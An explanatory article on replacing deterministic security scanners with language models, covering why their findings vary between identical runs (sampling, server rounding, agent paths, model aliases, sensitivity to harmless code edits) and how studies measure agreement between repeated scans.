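# Language models in place of deterministic security tools: varying results, invented content and trust

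## What security teams expect of a tool and what a language model does instead

Security teams use software to search source code, network records and lists of installed programs for weaknesses and signs of attack. Most of this software has long been deterministic, meaning that the same version, given the same rules and input, always returns the same output, though that output may be wrong. Since about 2023, teams have given part of this work to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes by choosing one likely piece of text after another, and it can give different answers to the same question.

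Semgrep, a company that sells a rule-based code scanner, got varying results when it tested AI coding agents on open-source web applications. In one test from its study *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), an agent searched about 60,000 lines of Python for a single kind of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Three runs of the same prompt on the same code returned three, six and then eleven findings, and the lists only partly overlapped. In the study's main experiment, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had found ten real flaws of this kind in the same application, so the run that returned three findings missed at least seven.

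### Tools that follow fixed rules

Static analysis, often shortened to SAST, searches source code for weaknesses by fixed rules, without running the code or relying on chance. According to Aikido, a security vendor, the scanner first parses the code into a tree of its grammatical parts and then follows data through the program. In the usual vocabulary, given in OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026), a source is where untrusted input enters, such as a form field, and a sink is where that input could do harm, such as a database query. If the data gets from source to sink and no step on the way makes it safe, the rule matches and the scanner reports a finding, meaning one security problem, real or not.

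A dependency checker has a simpler job. It reads the list of outside libraries an application uses and their version numbers, then looks each one up in a catalog of known vulnerabilities. The lookup gives the same answer until someone edits the catalog. A detection rule works on events instead of code. It might raise an alert when an account fails to log in twenty times within five minutes and then succeeds. The rule raises the same alerts every time it runs on the same log.

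The words "same rules and version" matter in the definition because customers of rule-based scanners do see their results change. Veracode's *4 Reasons Scan Results May Differ Over Time* explains to developers why scans of unchanged code a month apart can produce different findings. One reply on Salesforce Stack Exchange, a developers' forum, advises treating the Checkmarx scanner as non-deterministic because its vendor updates the rules and the engine, and because a query that finishes just inside a 60-minute limit on a quiet machine can time out on a busy one. Updates don't make a tool non-deterministic, since anyone can look up what changed, but the timeout is a real lapse in determinism. In OASIS's *Determinism*, a 2019 mailing-list message, one of the people who write SARIF, the standard file format for scan reports, called determinism "a tricky concept" and proposed turning the format's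 rules on deterministic output into advice.

### What repeatability is good for

A run is one complete execution of a tool on a given input, and repeatability is the degree to which identical runs give the same result. Repeatability gives security teams three benefits, which they tend to notice only after losing them.

Security teams expect to be able to compare scans over time. GitHub's *Improvements to the code scanning API* (2021) says that an alert's fix is dated to the first analysis that no longer detects it. To recognize an old finding in a new scan, GitHub uses fingerprints, short codes computed for each finding, and warns that users may see duplicate alerts without them. This approach assumes that the scanner will report a problem again if it is still there, which a language model does not reliably do. Semgrep describes how a tracking system then treats a missed vulnerability as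 fixed, and developers get a second ticket for the same flaw when a later scan finds it again. OpenAI's command-line scanner partly allows for this. According to Socket's *@openai/codex-security*, a copy of the scanner's documentation, its comparison of two scans can label a finding "unknown" as well as new, persisting, reopened or resolved, and a finding does not count as resolved if the later scan was incomplete or did not cover the same code.

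Repeatability also lets engineers test the tool itself. Someone who edits a rule can rerun the scanner on a fixed set of sample programs and attribute any difference to the edit. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran Snyk's own static scanner and five configurations of Claude on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each. The scanner's output never changed. For the least consistent Claude configuration, the score for agreement with the scanner's findings varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. An engineer who rewords that configuration's prompt and sees the score rise by two points can conclude very little from a single run. Snyk sells the scanner, and the scanner's findings served as the reference, so its perfect score is no evidence of accuracy, but the difference in repeatability doesn't depend on the choice of reference.

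An auditor who doubts a report can run the same version of a deterministic scanner on the same code and trace each finding to a rule that a person wrote. For this reason, Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* keeps traditional tools at the core of compliance programs and assigns frontier models to work where humans still review the findings. Aikido makes the same argument, and both companies have products to sell, but the argument doesn't depend on their word. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Security plugin, each report comes with a record of which version of the code the plugin scanned and how much effort the scan used. An auditor can reconstruct the input from that record but can't count on a second scan to produce the same findings, because "Scans are nondeterministic".

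### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose a model has read a database query and has written "This query is". It might give "vulnerable" a probability of 55% and "safe" 40%, with the rest spread over other words. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but at higher settings it will pick "safe" in some runs. The model continues from whichever word was picked, so one different word early on can lead to a different verdict with a different justification. Happe and Cito (2025) point out in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* that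 even settings that should remove the randomness do not always do so.

Security products usually run a model inside a harness rather than asking it a single question. The harness is software that supplies prompts, files and tools and collects the answer. The model can output a request to open a file or run a search. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model working in this loop is called an agent. OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan* describes the stages of one agent's work. The agent first lists what an attacker might want and where an attacker could get in. It then looks for candidate flaws, tests or otherwise checks each one, judges whether an attacker could realistically reach it, and writes the report. Each stage builds on text from earlier stages, so an agent that happens to open a different file in the first few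 minutes works from different material for the rest of the run.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system in which the variation between runs comes from the language model. A deterministic filter went through the code of Pillow, a Python image library, and passed the same 8,115 candidates to the model in each of ten runs. The model reported between 125 and 147 findings per run.

### Counting errors

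A false positive is a reported problem that is not real, and a false negative is a real problem that the tool does not report. Two ratios summarize them. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool reports. Take an invented program with ten real vulnerabilities and two scanners, one cautious and one eager:

| | Cautious scanner | Eager scanner |
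|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 5 | 20 |
| Real problems among them | 4 | 8 |
| False positives | 1 | 12 |
| False negatives | 6 | 2 |
| Precision | 4 of 5 = 80% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Recall | 4 of 10 = 40% | 8 of 10 = 80% |

Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a missed vulnerability would do and who has to read the twelve false reports. In practice, recall is harder to measure than precision, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real application contains. Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 findings from their main experiment by hand and could calculate only precision, which was 14% for Claude Code and 18% for OpenAI's Codex, both with 2025 models that are now well out of date. (Semgrep calls this the "true positive rate", a name that statisticians normally use for recall.)

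A hallucination is model output that states as fact something that is false or does not exist, which makes it different from a false positive. A rule-based scanner produces many false positives without inventing anything, because its rules also match harmless code. A model can flag a real vulnerability but cite a function that isn't in the code. The two errors often occur together. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traces some false positives of model-based detectors to hallucinated readings of the code, and finds that detectors flagged paths as dangerous even though code along them made the input safe.

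### Repeatable, correct and stable

People who call a model "unreliable" may mean that it gives different answers to the same input, that its answers are wrong, or that trivial edits to the input change its answers. A tool can have any one of these problems without the others.

In the benchmark by Tal and colleagues, the Claude configurations made the same mistake on one sample application in all 25 runs. The application builds a database query out of user input, as in a textbook SQL injection flaw, and passes it to a function named dbQuery. That function only prints the text and returns an empty list. There is no database to attack, but every run reported SQL injection, so a majority vote among the runs would have given the same wrong answer. Snyk's scanner correctly did not report a flaw. In another application, all 25 model runs reported an injection flaw that appears to be real, and the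 scanner missed it every time.

Deterministic tools make such errors because of their rules. OpenAI gives the example of an application that checks a web address against a list of permitted patterns and then decodes it. A static analyzer can detect the check, but it usually cannot determine whether the check is still valid after decoding has changed the address. If it wrongly accepts the check, it will do so every time it scans the same code.

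Stability means that a tool's verdict stays the same when a change to the code, such as renaming a variable or reformatting a line, does not affect what the program does. Models have a poor record here. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which small changes of this kind altered models' verdicts. Pixee's *Why AI Can't Audit Its Own Code, and What Should* describes a test by Replit, an AI coding company, in which detection of the same vulnerability depended on syntax that did not affect whether an attacker could exploit it. Replit sells the combination of rules and models that it was testing, and it presented the work as an informal case study. Happe and Cito cite an experiment in which the results of an early model, GPT-3.5-turbo, varied by 40% when only the format of the background information changed, for instance from plain text to JSON.

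Most harmless edits don't affect rule-based scanners, because they parse code into a tree that leaves out its layout. But a rule that looks for a dangerous function by name can miss it once a developer wraps it in a function with another name. Stability alone isn't worth much either, since a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would be perfectly repeatable and stable. A useful tool ignores harmless edits and responds to those that introduce or fix a vulnerability. *Trusting the Tool* reports that language models rarely judged both members of a pair correctly on PrimeVul, a benchmark that pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions.

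### Random tools that security teams already trust

A security tool can be useful even if its output varies. A fuzzer, for example, runs a program on random or randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Two fuzzing campaigns against the same program can take different routes and find different crashes. Developers value them anyway, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects. The variation is acceptable because the fuzzer saves the input that caused each crash, so anyone can run the program on that input again. Most crashes can be reproduced this way, though some depend on timing and are hard to reproduce.

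Some uses of language models look a lot like fuzzing. Happe and Cito recount how the researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code and ran the same prompt 100 times. Eight runs correctly identified a previously unknown vulnerability, which is a good result for a search. But a fuzzer produces an input that crashes the program, while a model produces only an argument in prose unless its harness requires more. Someone has to check that argument against the program, because running the model again doesn't test it, as the 25 reports of a nonexistent SQL injection show.

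An empty report also means different things from different tools. When a rule-based scanner reports nothing, the user at least knows that the code matched none of a specific set of rules. A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing gives no such guarantee about the inputs it never tried, and neither does a model run about the code the agent never opened.

### The work that models now do

Code review has moved furthest toward language models. It used to rest on static analysis and colleagues' judgment of each change. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* now offers models to review changes before they merge, work through backlogs of old vulnerability reports and run recurring checks. Alert triage, deciding which warnings deserve attention, used to rest on severity scores, written procedures and an analyst's experience. Anthropic's plugin can take over part of it by checking another scanner's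 findings against the code. Its documentation warns that the triage is more likely to reject a real finding when the list of findings describes it in only a few words, which is a stability problem in the sense above.

Threat intelligence, information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they exploit, used to come from lookups in curated databases and from reports with named sources. Happe and Cito observe that security professionals now also ask language models for this information instead of using dedicated search systems, and they mention anecdotal use of models for writing reports. Similarly, analysts used to write incident summaries from the logs and could point to the log entry behind each sentence.

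Teams have the least chance to double-check a finding when it automatically blocks a code change. Traditionally, a team would set a threshold, such as "no high-severity findings", and a deterministic scanner would stop any change that crossed it. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a model's findings block changes too. Anthropic's plugin has an automated GitHub job that can block a merge. According to Socket's copy of the documentation, OpenAI's scanner can install a hook that stops a developer from committing a change if the scan fails or reports a high-severity finding. But OpenAI's scans only report findings unless the user asks for more, and Anthropic tells customers to keep running their existing static analysis and dependency scanners alongside the plugin.

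## Why the same input can produce different output

Some of the variation in a model's findings is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The rest comes from rounding errors on busy servers, from agents that explore the code differently on each run, and from providers that replace a model without changing its name.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model first gives every possible next token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For token *i* with score $z_i$, at temperature $T$, the probability is

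$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.7 and "safe" 0.3 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares both numbers and then rescales them to add up to 1. The squares are 0.49 and 0.09, so the new probability of "vulnerable" is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. The table gives the result for other temperatures and the chance that two runs disagree.

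| Temperature | "vulnerable" | "safe" | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 0 | always | never | 0% |

At a temperature of zero, the formula that turns scores into probabilities would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. Changing the temperature never changes which token scores highest. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, exclude unlikely tokens before one is picked at random. A seed is the starting number for the random number generator, and the same seed leads to the same picks as long as the probabilities stay the same.

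In theory, a temperature of zero should make a model repeatable. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking models of the time each question ten times. At the recommended temperature of 0.2, every model changed its answer on at least one test. At zero, three of the five best models became consistent, but GPT-4 did not. It found an out-of-bounds write, a flaw that lets a program write to memory it shouldn't, in eight of ten runs when the prompt called it a "helpful assistant" and in two of ten when the prompt called it a "security expert".

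### Rounding errors and server load

Computers do a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of additions affects the result:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. On the first line, the 0.1 is too small to change the large number it is added to. On the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains.

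In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. The result for a row changed when the lab multiplied that row alone instead of as part of a matrix with 2,048 rows. Engineers often blamed the varying order on GPUs running many calculations at once, which may finish in any order, but the paper argues that this explanation is mostly wrong.

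Model servers create the same situation because they process requests from several users together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial sums. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. Users can't see how many other people are using the server, so the change looks random to them. If two tokens have almost the same score, the change in rounding can reverse their order, and the model then produces a different token even at a temperature of zero.

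The lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so counting distinct answers overstates how often the substance changes. The wording of a security report could likewise vary while its verdict stayed the same, but the same mechanism can also change the verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe".

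The lab fixed this by making the order of additions independent of the batch size. It rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, in which the model draws on earlier tokens. Ordinary attention software might split a list of 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 to use four cores, and into a different number of pieces at another time. The lab's version always uses pieces of 256, so the same list becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

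The deterministic software was slower, though the lab had made little effort to optimize it. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after the lab improved the attention code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers, then adopted the method. A team that runs an open-weight model can therefore get repeatable output if it accepts slower scans and keeps its hardware and software versions fixed, but a customer of a hosted model depends on what the provider chooses to run.

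In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how rounding affects token probabilities. They ran prompts 50 times each on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using four kinds of processor and batches of 2 to 16 requests. Among the ten most probable tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The larger changes were almost all in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and they grew with the batch size. Results differed little between models or processors.

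This pattern follows from softmax. With only two candidate tokens, a small change *d* in the difference between their scores changes the probability *p* of one by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. That is 0.25*d* when the tokens are equally likely but only 0.01*d* when *p* is 0.99. Rounding therefore matters at the few points where the leading tokens have similar probabilities. The test prompts were general-knowledge questions, so the study doesn't show how often this happens when a model reads code.

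For a hosted model at temperature 1, rounding is probably a minor cause of variation. If the model chooses between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, two runs will differ 42% of the time, and a rounding error that shifts the 70% to 72% barely changes that. Rounding matters most to users who have set the temperature to zero and expect identical results.

### What users can still set in late 2026

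Users of the newest models often can't lower the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values make a request fail. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says the previous version accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99, and doesn't support top-k. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts other temperatures, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention requests that set them. Even for models that accept a temperature of zero, Anthropic warns that "the results will not be fully deterministic".

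OpenAI imposed similar limits on its GPT-5 models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model supports only the default of 1. A third-party reference, *openai chat completions*, lists temperature and seed among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting only with reasoning switched off. It is unclear whether GPT-6 follows the same rules.

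Google seems to have been more permissive. An example in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a programming library, sets a temperature of 0.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That model predates Gemini 4, and the example includes no seed. A team that needs to control both temperature and seed can run an open-weight model itself.

Software between the user and the model can also discard a setting without warning. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores any temperature set for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in Agno's software for building agents. The code treated a temperature of 0 as unset, so requests used Anthropic's default, near 1.0. Users who had asked for the least random output therefore got output close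 to the most random, since Anthropic's scale runs from 0 to 1.

### Agents that take a different path

An agent makes many choices in one scan, such as which file to open, which search to run and which lead to drop. Suppose it faces 50 such choices and makes the same one as in the previous run 99% of the time. The chance that the two runs match completely is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. With 200 choices, it is 13%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation exaggerates the effect on findings because an agent can reach the same flaw by several routes. But it shows why a model whose single answers look stable can still produce scans that vary from run to run.

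*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when a model reasons at length before answering, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. In its experiments, changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version produced different responses.

Current models also decide how much work to do. Claude Fable 5.2 determines when to reason and for how long, within an effort level that the user sets. At the higher levels, Anthropic has seen the model start subagents, additional copies that work on part of a task, to review its own work. If one scan includes such a review and the next does not, a false positive might remain only in the second.

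*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, on two successive versions of Mongoose, a networking library. Both versions behaved identically and contained the same vulnerability. The agent found it in the earlier version. In the later one, a developer had moved a few lines that copy and send data into a helper function, which left two related function calls in separate files. The agent did not connect the calls, followed a false lead and used up its budget. The code change caused this failure, but an unlucky random choice early in a run could have a similar effect.

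Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed runs on six tasks that the agent had solved in the original code. In 80% of them, the agent did not run out of budget but stopped on its own and submitted a proof of concept, an input meant to trigger the vulnerability, that did not work. The failed runs also produced less text than the successful ones, averaging about 7,100 tokens compared with 8,700. A scan that finishes early and within budget may therefore still have failed.

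### New models behind old names

A team can keep its code, prompt and harness unchanged and still get a different model, because a model name can be an alias that the provider later points at another model. For example, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model named gpt-5.6-sol. OpenAI also lists some models under both an undated name, such as gpt-5.5, and a dated one, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. Teams usually request the dated name to pin the version, which means they keep getting the same model.

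Pinning works only as long as the provider runs the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how a model goes from active to legacy, then deprecated and finally retired. AWS promises to keep Claude Fable 5.1 until at least September 1, 2027. When a pinned model is retired, a team has to move to another one and test its prompts again.

Switching models can change the default effort level. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a request that doesn't specify the effort runs one level higher after a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the change shows up only in cost, speed and results.

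Two models can contribute to one scan. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers that decline some requests, and developers can choose to have Anthropic send those requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. The substitute model does not receive Fable's earlier reasoning. Security work seems especially likely to trigger such safeguards, since a defender's request to find a vulnerability can look the same as an attacker's. A provider could also replace a model with a cheaper, less precise version without telling anyone. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work on detecting such substitutions by comparing outputs, which is harder when outputs vary even without a substitution.

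Unlike an update to a scanner's rules, a new model comes with no list of changes that would explain why a finding disappeared. The only way to find out which verdicts have changed is to run both models on the same code, several times each if their output varies.

### Repeatable output from an undecided model

Suppose a team removes all of this variation by pinning an open-weight model, setting the temperature to zero and using the deterministic software. The model then examines a function and assigns a probability of 51% to "vulnerable" and 49% to "safe". At temperature 1, ten runs would split about evenly, showing that the two answers were almost equally likely. At zero, all ten return "vulnerable", so the verdict looks certain, even though a different GPU or a reworded prompt could change it in all ten runs. A fixed seed has the same drawback because, as Ullah and colleagues point out,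 another seed might produce another answer.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to its words in a single run could show how sensitive an answer is to rounding. But according to *openai chat completions*, OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 don't return these probabilities. The probability of the final word can also mislead when a model reasons first, because the reasoning in one run may make "vulnerable" almost inevitable, while another run might reach "safe" with the same apparent certainty.

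Ullah and colleagues also tested Code Llama 34B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a C function with an out-of-bounds write and on a repaired version. At temperature zero, the model gave the same answer in all ten runs of each standard prompt, but its answer depended on the prompt rather than on whether the code was vulnerable. With five of the six prompts it called both versions vulnerable, and with the sixth it called both safe.

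### Harmless edits that change the verdict

Fixing the randomness also doesn't make a model less sensitive to how code is written. A 2023 study by Ullah and colleagues, an early systematic test of this in security, covered eight models and 228 code samples: 48 written by hand, 30 from real projects and 150 altered versions. Some alterations were trivial, such as extra spaces or random new names, and others were meant to mislead. Changing names or adding library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for Google's PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. Extra spaces alone reversed one of PaLM 2's answers. When the researchers renamed unsafe functions "non_vulnerable", Code Llama went from right to wrong on nine of twelve samples, while GPT-4, given the same basic prompt, made no new mistakes.

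The prompt also affected the results. Of the 84 trivially altered samples, 12 turned a correct GPT-4 answer into a wrong one when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, while none did with the basic prompt. All eight models are long obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

Research from 2025 found the same problem, though not in every model. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites half a dozen studies in which renaming, reordering or reformatting code made detection worse. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested smaller models trained on code, using rewrites such as negating a condition and swapping its two branches. Most lost accuracy, but one, UniXCoder, lost only 0.1% on average. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scored models' explanations as well as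 their verdicts. Edits that preserved the code's meaning lowered this score by 26.7% with a basic prompt and by 14.5% with a prompt that included guidance on the type of weakness.

The October 2026 experiments by Zhu and colleagues used much more capable models and a stricter test. An agent succeeded only if it produced an input that crashed the vulnerable version of a program and not the repaired one. The researchers were looking for ways to hide vulnerabilities from attackers' agents, but a defender's agent would have the same difficulty. They compared simple artificial edits with 21 kinds of ordinary refactoring, meaning changes to the structure of code that leave its behavior alone, which they had collected from real projects. They checked each refactored program with its own tests and confirmed that the vulnerability was still there. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the results were:

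| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Reformatted | 66.7% |
| If-else rewritten as switch | 65.0% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Dead code inserted | 53.3% |
| Ordinary refactoring (mean of 21 kinds) | 36.8% |
| Loops rewritten as recursion | 31.6% |
| Variables and functions renamed | 23.3% |

Reformatting did not lower the success rate here, though it could still disrupt models in 2023. The small rise is probably noise, since success rates for individual edits moved by up to six percentage points depending on how many runs the researchers averaged. Renaming lowered the success rate most, but the new names were confusing ones that a careful developer would not choose. When the researchers told the agent which edit they had applied and let it rewrite the code before searching it, it recovered 25.9 points on average for the artificial edits and only 3.5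 for the refactorings.

The drop after refactoring is therefore the most relevant to everyday development, but it may be inflated because Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that the same agent had already solved in the original code. If edits helped about as often as they hurt, this selection alone would make the original code look easier than the edited code. Two results fit this explanation. Applying four of the refactorings in reverse also lowered the success rate, from 50% to between 0% and 33%, although on only four tasks. A few refactorings also raised the success rates of other models, in one case from 16.7% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. But across six combinations of model and harness, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. Whether an edit raises or lowers the success rate, the vulnerability is the same, so the agent's success depends on how the code around it is written.

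Extra runs and a larger budget did not close the gap between original and refactored code. The gap stayed within two percentage points whether the researchers used one run per task or averaged nine. Raising the budget from $2 to $8 per task increased success on the refactored code only to about 42%.

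## How much findings differ between identical scans

In 2026, several research teams each scanned the same code more than once with the same models and compared the reports. The agreement they found between runs ranged from 35% to 95%. The teams used different models and code, and they also measured agreement in different ways, which can produce very different figures for the same set of scans.

### What counts as the same finding

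Two runs rarely describe a flaw in the same words, so researchers need a rule for deciding when both have reported the same one. A strict rule requires the same type of flaw, in the same file, on the same line. Suppose one run reports SQL injection on line 40, where a program builds a database query, and another reports it on line 42, where the program sends the query. The strict rule counts these as two findings, each seen in one run, while a loose rule that compares only the type of flaw counts them as one finding seen in both. But if one run reported SQL injection only in the login page and the other only in the search page, the loose rule would also count those as one finding, hiding a real difference between the runs.

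Researchers can also group reports by root cause, counting two reports as one finding if a single change to the code would fix both. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) did this in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* and called the matching the hardest part of scaling up their study. Models described the same cause in different words or placed it at different points in the code, and some reports combined several causes.

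### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a model scans a program five times. Every run reports flaws A, B and C. Each run also reports one flaw that no other run does, from D in run 1 to H in run 5.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two runs by dividing the number of findings that both report by the number that at least one reports. Runs 1 and 2 share three findings and report five distinct findings between them, so their overlap is 3/5, or 0.60.

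A stricter measure is the share of all findings that appear in every run. The five runs report eight different flaws, and three appear every time, which gives 38%.

For each flaw, modal agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. All five runs report A, B and C, so those score 100%. Four of the five runs do not report D, so it scores 80%, as do E, F, G and H. The average is 88%.

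The table shows what happens to these figures if the model carries on in the same way for another five runs.

| Measure | Five runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of two runs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of findings in every run | 3 of 8 = 38% | 3 of 13 = 23% |
| Modal agreement | 88% | 92% |

The model's repeatability hasn't changed, but one measure has fallen and another has risen. Each extra run adds a finding that appears only once, which scores high on modal agreement because all the other runs leave it out. Modal agreement rises further if researchers include harmless places in the code that no run flags. Adding ten of these to the five-run example would raise it from 88% to 94%. For a yes-or-no verdict, modal agreement can't fall below 50%, even if the model answers at random.

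*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, August 2026) shows the same gap in real data. Four Claude models wrote Python code for 26 prompts, checked it for flaws and fixed what they found. Two static analyzers, CodeQL and Bandit, then scanned the fixed code, which passed, partly passed or failed depending on how many findings remained. Surikov ran each of two versions of this process ten times per model. On average, 81% of a prompt's runs ended in its most common verdict, but only about eight of the 26 prompts, or 30%, got the same verdict in all ten runs.

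Modal agreement in Surikov's tests ranged from 70% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, to 86% for Sonnet 4.6. Part of this agreement is due to one verdict being common. In the setup where Sonnet 4.6 reached 86%, about 75% of all results were passes, so agreement would have been at least about 75% even if passes had been randomly distributed across runs. The variation came from the models, which wrote and fixed a new program in each run, because the two analyzers that scanned the code are deterministic. The study therefore measures how much the security of a model's code varies, and it can't show how often a model would change its verdict on unchanged code.

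### Findings that recur and findings that appear once

In June 2026, Tal and colleagues at Snyk ran a benchmark that kept the code the same between runs. Each Claude configuration scanned every application five times, as part of 300 runs in total. Claude received the same prompt each time and could read the project's files, but not the list of 44 findings that Snyk's scanner had produced for the ten applications. The researchers called a model's finding "matched" if its type agreed with that of a finding on Snyk's list, and "unmatched" otherwise.

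The models produced 158 matched findings, counting each configuration separately, and 134 of them (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 unmatched findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. The configurations differed a lot, as the table shows. In the table, medium, high and max are effort levels.

| Configuration | Matched findings seen in all five runs | Unmatched findings | Seen in only one run | Seen in all five runs |
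|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 25 of 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 25 of 26 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 26 of 35 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 29 of 36 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 29 of 36 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

Spending more did not make the results more repeatable. A run of Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost 5.7 times as much as a run of Opus 4.6 at medium effort, and it produced many more findings that never reappeared in repeat scans. Opus 4.6 was more consistent partly because it reported fewer findings. At medium effort, it found 68% of the flaws on Snyk's list, compared with 81% for either Sonnet configuration.

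Two of the unmatched findings, both reports of SQL injection, recurred in every run of every configuration. One was the false alarm about the function dbQuery, where the models apparently flagged code that looked like a database query without confirming that any database would receive it.

The other report is probably correct. It concerns a to-do list application that deletes an entry by appending its identifier to the text `DELETE FROM todos WHERE id =` and sending the result to a real database. If nothing checks the identifier first, an attacker could send `1 OR 1=1` instead of a number. That condition is true for every row, so the database would delete the whole list. Tal and colleagues' scanner did not report this flaw, which they describe as a likely gap in the product. They say Snyk is using the result to improve detection.

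Each configuration counts separately, so if every run cited the same line, these two reports account for ten of the 22 unmatched findings that appeared in all five runs. Five of those ten would be false and five probably real, and a user who trusted findings because they recurred would have accepted all ten.

The paper's main result is that matched findings were stable and unmatched ones were not. This result calls for caution because "matched" means only that Snyk's own product also reported the finding. The paper says that true positives were usually stable, but it did not establish which findings were true. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not ground truth and plan to add an independent reference in a later version.

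The two groups also had different matching rules. A matched finding only had to be of the right type, while an unmatched one counted as a repeat only if its type, file and line all agreed. Suppose a model reports a missing rate limit on line 20 in one run and on line 60 in the next. Both runs get credit if that type is on Snyk's list; otherwise, they count as two findings that each appeared once. This difference in rules must account for some of the gap between 85% and 14%, but the published figures don't show how much.

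Even with equal rules, matched findings would probably be more stable, because a flaw that two very different tools both report is likely to be obvious. All five configurations found every command injection and every hardcoded password on Snyk's list. They found between 8% and 48% of the missing resource limits on that list, such as limits on the number of requests a user may send.

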